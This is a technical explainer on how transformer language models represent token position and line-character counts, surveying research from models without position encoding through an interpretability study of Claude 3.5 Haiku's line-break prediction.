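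Alternatively, both problems may have the same cause. In a sum, unlike in prose, neighbouring positions can have very different roles. One may hold the last digit of a number and the next a plus sign, so it helps if the model gives them very different vectors. When the numbers are longer or shorter than in training, the digits move to positions that the model has learned to treat as something else.

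In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) found support for this by training a tiny model with a learned position table on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The model got 92% right, but only 0.08% when the same sums were written in a longer layout, with an extra zero in front of each number (049+007 instead of 49+07). Including the longer layout in training raised accuracy on it to 44%, but accuracy on the original layout fell to 59%.

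Models can also generalise to other lengths without a smooth position code. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave each digit a learned vector for its place within its number. They wrote numbers with the last digit first, so that within a sum the units digits shared one vector, the tens digits another, and so on. This code is not smooth along the text because it restarts at each new number. Yet models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. During training, the count began at a random value between 1 and 100, so the models had already learned vectors for the later places.

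## How absolute position appears in models that are never given it

GPT-2 gets absolute position from a learned table of position embeddings, but many models are never given it. Rotary encoding supplies only the offsets between tokens, and some models have no source of position information except the causal mask. Researchers can still read absolute position from the hidden states of both kinds of model. In Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding, the average hidden state at each position moves along a smooth curve as position increases.

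In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with different position encodings. Perplexity was 13.10 with no encoding, 13.05 with a learned table, 12.93 with the sinusoidal code, and 12.51 with a penalty that grows with distance, as in BLOOM. They then trained a small network to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023, from its hidden state at each layer. For the model with no encoding, the network could only guess at the input layer, but it did much better within four layers. By the middle layer, its error was about as small as for the model with a learned table. Its predictions were accurate early in the text and less accurate later.

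Shuffling all the tokens before a randomly chosen one raised the loss on that token from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model depends on word order, but not that it needs absolute position, because shuffling would also raise the loss of a model that tracked only the offsets between tokens.

Haviv and colleagues suspected that the causal mask lets the model infer how many tokens come before each one. BERT-style models have no such mask. When Haviv and colleagues trained one without position encoding, its perplexity was 147, compared with about 4 for versions with an encoding.

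### How an average can count

Attention weights sum to one, so a head can't count tokens by adding them up, but its output can still depend on position because one token's share of the average shrinks as more tokens are included. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the current token and all earlier ones, and only the first token, at index 0, has a distinctive value vector v. At index t the head averages t + 1 values, so its output contains v/(t + 1). The coefficient of v is 0.5 at index 1, 0.1 at index 9 and 0.01 at index 99.

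These outputs lie on a straight line from v towards zero, and they get closer together as they approach zero. The step from index 0 to index 1 covers half the line, while the step from 99 to 100 covers about a ten-thousandth of it. Later layers would have to spread the points out and bend the line to produce a spiral.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single layer with this mechanism can put absolute position into the hidden state. In the construction, one number in the hidden state is 1 for a start-of-text token and 0 for every other token. A head whose keys are all identical averages this number over the tokens up to and including the current one, which gives 1/t at position t, counting from 1. The layer's feed-forward network can then convert 1/t into t if it is wide enough.

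They also prove that later heads can use this number to attend by relative position. The query at position t contains the pair (1, −t) and the key at position i contains (i, 1). Their inner product is

1 × i + (−t) × 1 = −(t − i)

so the score falls by one for each step back, like BLOOM's penalty. The −t is the same for every key and cancels when the head converts scores into weights. A preference for recent tokens therefore needs only the position stored in the keys, and a straight line is good enough for that.

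Singling out the token three places back takes a curve, which the feed-forward network could provide by writing sines and cosines of t instead.

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Converting 1/t into t is also hard to do precisely, because 1/t changes by only about a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. Even a little content information in the same direction would hide that difference, which fits the fuzzy predictions late in the text. Learning may also be slow. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), a model without positional encoding had a higher loss than a rotary model throughout training on 16 billion tokens, and its heads that attend by position developed more slowly.

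Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of models trained on a small artificial command language. The patterns of the model without position encoding were most like those of T5's scheme, which adds a learned number to each attention score based on the range its offset falls in, and least like those of the sinusoidal and rotary models. This suggests that its heads learn to attend by offset, but the similarity doesn't show how the hidden states store position.

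### Position without a marked first token

An even average loses this signal if no token is special. Dong and colleagues point out that when the values at every position have the same mean over many texts, their running average has that mean too. The average position vectors would then all be identical.

A head that gives some values more weight than others avoids this. Suppose each token's value is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the head gives each 1 three times the weight of each 0. The average output is 0.5 with one token, 0.625 with two and 0.67 with three. It approaches 0.75 in long texts, because a longer text is more likely to contain a 1. In a simulation with continuous values, Dong and colleagues found the same quick rise and plateau. The positions again lie on a straight line, with the later ones crowded at one end.

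Hidden states can also carry position when their average is the same at every position. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) studies an untrained transformer with random weights and random inputs. Its attention is almost even across positions 1 to t, so the output at position t is roughly an average of t unrelated vectors. That average has 1/t the variance of a single vector, so its typical length shrinks as 1/√t, to half its initial value at position 4 and a tenth at position 100.

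The model adds the average to the token's own vector before layer normalisation. The size of the token's vector does not depend on position, so the proportions of the mixture change along the text. Normalisation does not erase this change, though it would erase a difference in length alone. After training on ordinary text, the lowest layer showed nearly the same decline in variance, while higher layers departed from it.

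This account explains two of the earlier results. Late positions are hard to read because 1/t flattens out as t grows. Models that fill in missing words fail because every token averages over the whole text, so the variance is the same at every position.

Zuo and colleagues looked at the direction of the running average instead of its length. The averages over the first 100 and the first 101 tokens share nearly all their terms, so they point almost the same way. If the values are unrelated and equally long, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions m and n, with m smaller than n, is

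√(m/n)

When one position is double another, the cosine between them is always 0.71, an angle of 45°, whether the positions are 10 and 20 or 500 and 1,000. Similarity thus depends on the ratio between positions, not on the offset. Positions 990 and 1,000 are ten tokens apart, just like 10 and 20, but the angle between them is less than 6°.

To measure the effect, they counted how often the nearer of two earlier tokens had the more similar hidden state. Chance would give about 50%. In untrained six-layer models, the figure rose to 97–99% after one layer. In models trained on short digit tasks, it was 80–95% after one layer, 96–98% after two and 76–85% after the last. The pattern nearly vanished when they made the initial weights ten times as large as usual, because attention is then no longer spread almost evenly.

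Zuo and colleagues applied the same test to the lengths of the hidden states. In the last layer of the trained models, the lengths were in the expected order only 43–85% of the time, depending on the task. Small probes also predicted position better from similarity than from length. Similarity is therefore the more robust signal after training, although they doubt that either one fully explains how their models reach perfect accuracy.

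Their task sequences had at most 22 tokens, and the formula suggests that the signal fades in longer texts. Dawes and colleagues confirmed this in untrained models given 8,000 tokens. Far into the text, the outputs of attention over the full text were so alike that most distances could not be told apart.

The three signals have different shapes, although the length and the direction belong to the same running average:

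| Signal | At position 4 | At position 100 | Shape over many texts | Visible in average position vectors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a marked first token | 0.25 of v | 0.01 of v | One straight line | Yes |
| Length of the running average | 0.5 of its initial length | 0.1 of its initial length | Nested shells around a common centre | No |
| Direction of the running average | 27° from position 5 | 5.7° from position 101 | A different path in each text | No |

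Averaging across texts removes length and direction because the texts contain different words, which contribute different directions. Consistent with this, Zuo and colleagues found that probes on untrained models did worst when given the whole hidden state and much better when given only its similarity to the last token's. The smooth curves in averaged hidden states must therefore come from something that stays the same across texts, such as a marked first token or a head's fixed preferences. None of these mechanisms predicts a spiral, so the turns must come from later processing.

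### From the first few tokens to the whole text

Dong and colleagues tracked the average position vectors through the layers of a 1.1-billion-parameter model they had converted from rotary encoding to no position encoding by further training. After the first layer, only the vectors for about the first four tokens stood apart, and the rest were bunched together. By the seventh layer, the vectors were spread out evenly. The rotary models Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B show the same bunching after their first layer.

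Later tokens seem to get their position vectors from the first few tokens. When Dong and colleagues removed the values of the first four tokens from the attention heads, the average position vectors beyond position 256 no longer resembled the originals (cosine similarity −0.16). Removing only the text-specific part of those values left the vectors almost unchanged (0.999), as did removing the values of tokens 4 to 256 (0.98).

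Removing the first tokens' values also raised perplexity above 1,000, so some of the change may reflect general damage, as with the deletions in Pythia. A model that had never had a position encoding depended less on the first tokens, with a similarity of 0.70 after the same removal.

Restricting attention gives clearer evidence. In another version without position encoding, each token could attend only to the most recent 512 tokens. The number of positions with recognisably different average vectors grew by about 512 with each layer after the first. Positions too far from the start of the text to have been influenced by it all had the same average vector. We would expect this if position information spreads from the start of the text by one window per layer.

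Dong and colleagues also stretched the whole curve by changing how strongly later tokens attend to the first few. When they multiplied only those attention scores by 1.2, the position vectors changed about 2.4 times more slowly along the text, so a token near position 2,400 had roughly the vector that position 1,000 had before.

The dilution mechanism predicts this kind of shift. If a head gives the first token b times the weight of any other, its output far into the text is about bv/t, the same as at position t/b without the boost. More attention to the start therefore makes a token appear earlier than it is. The shift is the best evidence that the models derive position partly from the first tokens' share of attention, since the intervention changes that share and the curve moves in the predicted direction.

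The same idea helps explain why these models fail on long texts. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model without position encoding on 2,048-token texts. At that length, its perplexity on books was 14.6, compared with 14.5 for a rotary model. At 4,096 tokens it was 327, and the failure began at the length where attention started to spread over more tokens. Multiplying all attention scores by 1.2, with no further training, reduced perplexity at 4,096 tokens to 16.0. In Dong and colleagues' measurements, scaling every score stretched the position curve by a factor of 2.6, about as much as scaling the first tokens' scores did.

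Some models without a position encoding in their full-text layers lack absolute position. Dawes and colleagues cite Puvvada and others, whose probes could read absolute position when every layer attended to the full text, but not when such layers alternated with layers that attend only to a short window. A window layer provides another measure of distance. If it averages evenly over the last w tokens, two outputs d tokens apart share a fraction 1 − d/w of their terms, and their cosine similarity is approximately the same fraction. Unlike √(m/n), this value doesn't depend on where the pair is in the text.

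In trained models of this mixed type, the full-text heads learn to favour recent tokens. It is less clear why absolute position disappears, because the full-text layers could still produce it by diluting a marked first token. Perhaps an absolute code adds little when the model already has a usable relative one, but these studies don't test that.

### Absolute position in rotary attention

Rotary scores are purely relative only if the queries and keys contain no position information before rotation. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* measures how far trained models depart from purely relative scores. For each head, it uses 4,000 pairs of a query at position i and a key at position j. It first fits the scores with a separate free parameter for every offset i − j. This "saturated" baseline can capture any pattern that depends only on the offset, including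 rotary encoding's sum of cosines.

The study then adds i and j themselves as predictors and measures dependence on absolute position by the resulting increase in R², the share of variation explained. Because i and j enter only as linear terms, this measure could miss a head whose response to absolute position is wave-like.

The increase averages only 0.014 across heads in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B, though the strongest head in Mistral reaches 0.24. Random tokens gave about the same average as real text in Llama-3.2-1B, so the effect does not come from how documents typically open or from other patterns in their text.

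One source is the causal mask. To turn scores into weights, a head divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for all visible tokens, and that sum has more terms later in the text. Suppose the exponentials are 1 for the current token, ½ for the previous one, ¼ for the one before that, and so on. The current token gets 100% of the weight at index 0, 67% at index 1, 57% at index 2, and soon about 50%. The weights near the start therefore depend on absolute position, even though the scores depend only on the offset.

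The other source is the hidden state. If earlier layers have added position information to it, that information enters the queries and keys. In the study, switching off rotation raised the measure to between 2.1 and 3.2 times its normal value, so the hidden states must contain absolute position that rotation only partly obscures.

To separate the sources, the study removed the causal mask without retraining the models. It assumed that the two contributions simply add up, so that whatever remained came from the hidden state and whatever disappeared came from the mask. The shares assigned to the mask depend heavily on how one averages:

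| Model | First five positions | All positions | Average of the layers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62% | 64% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80% | 91% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 88% | 34% |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. In Mistral, the hidden state's share is at least about 50% in every layer, yet only 12% overall. An overall share can't be lower than the lowest share in any layer, so the figures must come from different samples or calculations. The ranking of Llama and Mistral is therefore uncertain, but the mask has the largest share in Qwen by every measure.

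It is also doubtful that the contributions simply add up. Removing the mask changes the hidden states, because tokens can now attend to later ones, which never happened in training. The study therefore treats the split as approximate. In Llama, the measure for positions 5 to 11 rose slightly without the mask, from 0.080 to 0.090, which would give the mask a negative share at those positions.

The study defines its measure on the scores, before the head divides by the sum, so the growing sum can affect those scores only through earlier layers, by changing what they write into the hidden state. A running average creates position in a model with no encoding in much the same way. It is therefore safer to treat the "mask" share as everything that disappears when the mask is removed, including any position the mask had helped to put into the hidden states.

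In all three models, absolute position matters most at the beginning. In Llama, the measure is 0.296 for queries in the first five positions, 0.080 in the next seven and 0.032 in the thirteen after that. It is small beyond the first 25 tokens and falls to 0.003 by positions 200 to 255. Both a growing sum and a diluted first token would produce this pattern, since each new token changes them less than the one before.

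### The start token as a reference point

The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. Llama and Mistral begin every text with the same start token, so its hidden state at each layer is the same whatever follows. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* found that the norm of this hidden state did not vary across eight prompts. The start token therefore gives later tokens the kind of fixed reference point that the dilution mechanism needs.

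To test the landmark's role in Llama-3.2-3B, the study removed the mask to isolate the hidden-state contribution, then replaced the start token's embedding with that of a random token. For the first five positions, the measure fell from 0.115 to 0.068, a drop of about 40%. The total had been 0.288 with the mask in place, so the start token's embedding accounts for roughly 16% of it. The study does not identify the sources of the rest.

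Replacing the first token's hidden state with an average from the middle of the same text lowered the measure to 0.089 when applied at one layer, but raised it to 0.147, or 128% of its original value, when applied at every layer. The study attributes the increase to the replacement varying between texts, whereas the original state was constant, and to this variation being counted as position in the regression. It does not test this explanation separately.

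The explanation also fits the experiment's design poorly, because without the mask the first token can attend to the whole text, so its hidden state already varies between texts. The 40% drop shows that the start token's embedding matters under these conditions, but it is weak evidence of how much the landmark matters in normal operation.

Other interventions on Llama-3.2-1B found no single place where absolute position enters. Removing the direction that best predicts position lowered the measure by 3%. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token lowered it by 8%, while switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17%. The landmark may be important for building the position code in early layers without being the main thing later heads read.

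An earlier paper by the same researchers, *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025), describes the start token as the origin of a coordinate system. In Llama and other models with standard rotary encoding, tokens often give it 30–40% of their attention. In Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2, which the paper describes as using slower rotations, several tokens share this role. In BERT, the origin moves from the start of the text towards the end across successive layers.

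Ruscio and colleagues argue that the first token has this role in standard rotary models because it is at position 0, where the rotation angle is zero. But adding the same number to every position would leave all rotary scores unchanged, so an angle of zero gives no advantage in itself.

In the later study, attention also seemed to follow the token rather than the position. When the researchers moved the start token to position 8, most of the attention moved with it, with average weights of 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral. Qwen has no automatic start token, and whichever token comes first takes its role. Two heads in an early layer of Qwen pass on that token's identity, which explains 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of their outputs. The landmark in Qwen therefore differs from text to text, so any position code built on it must either work despite that variation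 or rely on something that all first tokens share.

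## Counting characters since the last line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Llama and Mistral can use the start token as a fixed reference point, but in text with a fixed line width, the useful reference point is the last line break, which changes with every new line. Source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction, starting from the lengths of individual tokens.

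The test text was varied prose, stripped of its line breaks and rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Each line was broken at the last word boundary that fit. Haiku adapts to all of these widths, and by the third line it gives the line break a high probability in the right places.

### Why the count is in characters

Tokens average about 4.5 characters but vary a lot, so ten tokens might fill 30 characters of a line or 60. The input doesn't include these lengths, because each token arrives only as a number in a vocabulary list. The number of tokens since the last line break therefore only roughly shows how full the line is. For a better estimate, the model has to learn how long each token is and add up the lengths.

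The main example in the study is a short text about choosing a chemical element, with an unstated limit of 50 characters per line. Its last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, including the space before it, so a line break should come first. If the element were tin, the line would reach only 46 characters and the word would fit. To get both cases right, a model needs the current character count, the line width and the length of the next word.

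Earlier lines only put bounds on the width. The first line of the example has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so this break fits any limit from 49 to 52. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Haiku uses the lengths of earlier lines as an approximate width. They did not try to establish how well it combines the bounds from different lines.

### The curve and its ten features

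The character count includes the current token, so it is 42 at "called". As the count rises from 1 to 150, the average hidden state follows a curve through six dimensions. The curve looks like a helix in the three strongest dimensions and twists in a more complicated way in the other three.

Ten sparse features mark points along this curve. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the hidden states from these ten features alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, so the count is represented more coarsely towards the end of a long line. Animals' perception of number similarly becomes coarser as numbers grow.

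The count is also somewhat noisy. Probes trained on the hidden state after the second layer to pick one of the 150 counts had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud (2025) describes how a larger sparse dictionary might keep cutting the same curve into shorter pieces, and so learn far fewer distinct features of the data than it has room for. This doesn't seem to happen with the character count. Dictionaries of three sizes learned features with very similar ranges, perhaps because the start of the line fixes where the first feature must go.

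The dictionaries also split some ranges among several features. Three features are active between about 20 and 45 characters, but one is active at every line width, one mainly in wide lines, and one mainly when the line is nearly full.

### Why a good linear fit does not imply a straight line

The linear probe's R² of 0.985 is consistent with the count lying along either a straight line or a curve. If 150 points lie at equal intervals around a semicircle, a linear probe that uses only the coordinate along the diameter predicts each point's number with an R² of 0.986. The other coordinate rises and then falls again, so it doesn't improve the prediction, and the probe doesn't detect it.

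Karkada and colleagues prove a more general result for closed curves made of sine and cosine waves. A linear probe can add up the waves with weights that make the total rise almost steadily around the curve. If each circle turns at a different whole-number multiple of the slowest speed, the best probe has an R² of 0.61 with one circle, 0.76 with two and 0.83 with three. The remaining error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. These R² values are fairly low because the prediction has to jump back down where a closed curve returns to its start. Haiku's curve is open, so its probe's prediction doesn't have to make this jump.

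PCA on the average vectors distinguishes a straight line, which would have all its variance in one direction, from a semicircle, which would need two.

### Ringing

The bends also show up when we compare the average vector for one count with those for all the others. The cosine similarity is high for nearby counts, falls below zero for counts further away, and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, a term from signal processing for the ripples on either side of a sharp peak. The same pattern appears in the probes and in the directions of the sparse features. GPT-2's position table was an earlier example.

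Ringing arises when a model represents many values in few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example of points on a circle. Ideally, each point's vector would be similar to those of its close neighbours and at right angles to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions but not in five.

Any pattern of similarity that depends only on the angle φ between two points is a sum of cosine waves around the circle. A sharp peak needs many of these waves. The constant term takes up one dimension, and every other wave takes up two, one for its sine and one for its cosine. Five dimensions therefore have room for the constant, the wave that completes one cycle and the wave that completes two. If the ideal peak is very narrow, all the waves have nearly equal weight, and the similarity becomes

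(1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ) / 5

| Angle between the points | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The similarity dips below zero at 108° and rises again at 180° because the faster waves that would have cancelled these swings are missing. Even so, this pattern has the smallest total squared error of any five-dimensional approximation to the ideal one.

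As Haiku refines its count over the first four layers, the central peak narrows and the secondary peaks rise, which we would expect if the curve bends more sharply.

### Why the count needs more than one dimension

One reason for the extra dimensions is that they let the curve bend more, which makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart. As in GPT-2, layer normalisation removes differences in length, so a model can't gain much by making its vectors longer. Suppose no vector may be longer than 1. If 150 counts lie on a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 0.013 apart. On a circle of radius 1, they are 0.042 apart. If the count moves around three circles at once, making one, two and three turns over the 150 characters, the distance grows to 0.09 while the vector's length stays at 1.

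Gurnee and colleagues show with a simulation that packing alone can create ripples. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and let each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, and their similarities had two secondary peaks. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball. Other researchers have found this shape in language models' vectors for colours, dates and years.

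The other reason is that an attention head has to compare the count with the line width to detect the end of a line. If each were a single number, the head's inner product would multiply them. A count of 40 in a 50-character line and a count of 20 in a 100-character line would both give 2,000, although the first line has 10 characters left and the second has 80. With a curve, the head can rotate the count onto the width so that the score peaks at a chosen difference between them.

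The model could also compare the character count with the line width using a straight line instead of a curve. Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction for models without position encoding uses a straight line plus a constant. The same method would here give a score equal to the count minus the width, which rises steadily as the line fills up. The advantage of a curve is that different heads can respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line.

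A need for resolution would explain why Haiku's curve bends, and the need for comparison would explain why it bends so regularly, which packing leaves open. A single matrix can come close to moving every point of Haiku's curve one step along it, as it can for a curve made of sine and cosine waves, but no single matrix does this for the simulated curve. Sine and cosine waves capture at most 10% less of the variance of Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which capture as much as any set of directions of that size can. The waves fit imperfectly partly because the code gets coarser at higher counts.

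### Rotating the count onto the line width

Line-break tokens have a separate position code for the line width, the number of characters between one line break and the next. This code has its own sparse features and curve. To compare this curve with the one for the character count, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each possible value of each quantity.

In the hidden state, the probe for a given count is most similar to the probe for the equal width, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. The count and width curves therefore follow the same order but lie mostly in different directions. Some attention heads, which the study calls boundary heads, align them. Applying the QK matrix of one such head raises the cosine similarity to nearly 1 and lines up each count with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produces almost no pattern.

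Suppose the previous line was 49 characters long and the head has an offset of 5. It could then detect the end of the current line as follows:

1. The key at the previous line break contains the point for a width of 49.
2. The query at the current token contains the point for the character count, rotated to match a width 5 characters larger.
3. At a count of 20, the query matches a width of 25, so the head gives the line break little attention.
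4. At a count of 44, the query matches a width of 49, and the head gives the line break a lot of attention.

The same rotation works at other widths. In text with 80-character lines, the head responds most at a count of 75. The rotation also works when vertical bars or double line breaks separate the lines, because the QK matrix handles the distance, while the value matrix determines what the head copies from the separator.

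Ringing makes some scores rise again at the wrong distance. These secondary peaks are lower than the main one, and exponentiating the scores to get weights widens the gap, so they have little effect.

The sinusoidal code of 2017 was designed for this kind of rotation, but GPT-2's head 2.2 finds the previous token differently. Haiku's boundary heads are therefore stronger evidence that a trained model uses the bends of a position curve. However, the near-perfect alignment is between probes, each representing an exact count or width. The count is noisy in real text, so the match is probably less precise there.

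### Estimating the remaining characters with several heads

The output of one boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain on the line. The study's first example head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. The third head's output can therefore distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

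The boundary heads have different offsets. One aligns equal counts and widths, another shifts the count towards larger widths, and another shifts it towards smaller widths. Haiku has several sets of these heads in different layers, usually with about three heads per set and similar offsets across sets.

Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, because it varies mainly with how much attention the head gives to the line break. Together, the outputs trace a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of remaining characters spaced fairly evenly along it. These two dimensions account for 92% of the variance in the code for the remaining characters. This code may need fewer dimensions than the one for the character count because it covers a smaller range. Gurnee and colleagues measured it only up to 40 remaining characters.

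Two experiments tested whether Haiku uses this code. Removing the code's two dimensions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average vector for the true number of remaining characters with the average for another number changed the probability of a line break. Haiku therefore uses the result of the comparison as well as computing it.

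### Deciding whether the next word fits

The boundary heads supply the number of remaining characters, but predicting a line break correctly also depends on the length of the next word. About a third of the way through the network, features respond to an approaching line end regardless of the next word. Later features activate only if the likely next word is too long for the remaining space. In the "aluminum" example, one of these raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature for the approaching line end and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum". Other features suppress the line break when the next word only just fits.

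Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in subspaces at almost right angles. The sums of the two vectors therefore form a grid, with each combination at its own point, and a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. If both quantities lay along the same direction, 3 characters remaining with a 7-character word would give the same sum as 7 characters remaining with a 3-character word, even though only the first case needs a line break. The curves for the two quantities bend only moderately here, which doesn't matter much when they cover just 1 to 15 characters.

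Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to the average vectors in three dimensions and tested it on real text. If we pick one place where a line break comes next and one where it doesn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors come from the boundary's simplicity and some from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

Haiku doesn't seem to transfer the probability of every word that is too long to fit on the line to the line break, although a model could work this way. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and the two distributions were quite different.

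### How attention heads build the curve

All of this depends on an accurate character count, which Haiku begins to compute from token lengths already contained in the starting vectors. If these vectors are averaged separately for each token length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages lie roughly on a circle and oscillate along a third direction. Haiku then has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.

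A single head could do this in a simple way. Suppose every token since the line break gets 5% of the head's attention, and the line break gets the rest. The line break contributes nothing to the output, while each token contributes a fixed vector multiplied by its length. After tokens of 4, 6 and 3 characters, the output is

0.05 × (4 + 6 + 3) = 0.65

times the fixed vector. The output is proportional to the character count, but it lies on a straight line. The method also stops working after 20 tokens, when the line break has no attention left to give up.

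Haiku's first-layer heads use the line break as an attention sink, but each shifts its attention away at a different distance. One head gives nearly all its attention to the line break for about four tokens. Over those tokens, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80, which is reasonable for a line that has just started. The head then spreads its attention over roughly the last four to eight tokens, and its output favours a count of about 40. This estimate drops to between 10 and 35 if the tokens are short and rises above 40 if they are long. While the head's attention is split between the line break and the later tokens, its output is a mixture of the two estimates.

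The curve comes from adding the outputs of several such heads. As one head shifts its attention from one fixed vector to another, its output can only move along the straight segment between them. If one head does this over the first five tokens of a line and another does it over the next five, the sum of their outputs moves in one direction, then turns a corner and moves in another. With more heads and more gradual shifts, the corners become a smooth curve.

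The measurements fit this account. The output of each important first-layer head lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of these outputs is curved. Second-layer heads receive this curved code as input, so their outputs are curved too, and they refine the first layer's estimate of the count. The outputs of five first-layer heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93. With 11 heads from the first two layers, R² rises to 0.97. The feed-forward networks affect the count only about a quarter as much as attention does, so Gurnee and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

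The mechanism resembles how a model without position encoding can count from a marked first token. In both cases, position depends on how much attention a landmark receives. Here the landmark is the most recent line break, so the count restarts with each line. Haiku computes line width by a similar method, but partly with different heads. At a line break, the current token is also a landmark, so a head that measures the finished line has to attend to the previous line break.

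### Replacing the count

To test whether Haiku uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's leading principal components from the hidden state at one early layer. The loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. Removing random subspaces of the same size did not have this effect.

A subspace can contain more than one kind of information, so removing it might do other damage. According to the study, this is less of a concern here because the count is present at nearly every token, so unrelated features are unlikely to share its directions. The effect of removing the subspace was largely limited to line breaks, which supports this argument.

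In a more precise test, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" example. They subtracted the average vector for a count of 42 and added the average for another count at the last two tokens in three early layers, keeping the usual distance between the two counts. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the vectors was enough to change Haiku's prediction of a line break.

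This experiment shows that the subspace controls the count. But the substituted vectors all lie on the natural curve, so the evidence that the curve's bends matter still comes mainly from the boundary heads.

### Visual illusions

Gurnee and colleagues also used what they had learned to make Haiku miscount. Normally, the heads that count characters attend from one line break to the previous one. In listings of code changes, some of them also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section, where it makes sense to begin a new count.

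When Gurnee and colleagues inserted this string into the "aluminum" example without changing the line lengths, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the string disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break. The researchers compare the effect to visual illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter.

They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Without an insertion, the probability of a line break was 79%. Most strings lowered it moderately, and the line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few strings lowered it much more, mostly ones used in code or as separators, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads generally disrupted the prediction more.

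This correlation supports the explanation, but a string from computer code could also make a line break less likely for other reasons, for example by changing what kind of text the model predicts. Restoring the original attention while leaving the string in place would distinguish between the two explanations.

Another experiment is harder to explain that way. Haiku had to choose the shorter of two pieces of text, and adding "@@" to one of them could change its answer, regardless of the order of the choices. But if the text after "@@" was longer than the other piece, Haiku chose the other piece as the shorter one. We would expect this if "@@" restarts the count.

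### Features and curves as two descriptions

The sparse features and the curve describe the same code, and a boundary head can also be described either way. In terms of features, each pair of a count feature and a width feature interacts with its own strength, so predicting what the head does requires the whole table of strengths. In terms of curves, the head aligns the count and width curves by rotating one onto the other with a fixed offset.

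Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of the feature description a complexity tax. The curve is simpler, but they could draw it only after they knew which quantity to average over. They had first failed to understand the task with probes and patching alone. They were probing for a mixture of token position and line width, and did not expect the width to be present only at line breaks. They found the right quantities through the features. At first, dozens of features seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and their roles became clear only when the researchers measured them on artificially wrapped text.

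The same approach revealed other position codes in Haiku. One family of features records how many characters were left when a line ended. This helps the model predict the first word of the next line, because a word shorter than the remaining space would have fit on the previous line. Other features track the row or column of a table. Probes trained to predict the row or column show ringing, and in three dimensions they form the baseball-seam curve.

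### What the study leaves open

The account covers the main steps for ordinary prose with a constant line width. It doesn't explain how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines, though the model might use the longest or an average that favours recent ones. The study also leaves out documents whose line width changes, words made of several tokens, and cases where several next words of different lengths are likely. It describes the steps that depend on meaning, such as predicting that the next word is "aluminum", only in terms of sparse features, without a geometric description.

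Gurnee and colleagues present their work as proof that such structures exist, not as a general method for finding them. Character count was convenient because they could calculate it exactly for every token. Averaging hidden states this way would be much harder for a quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

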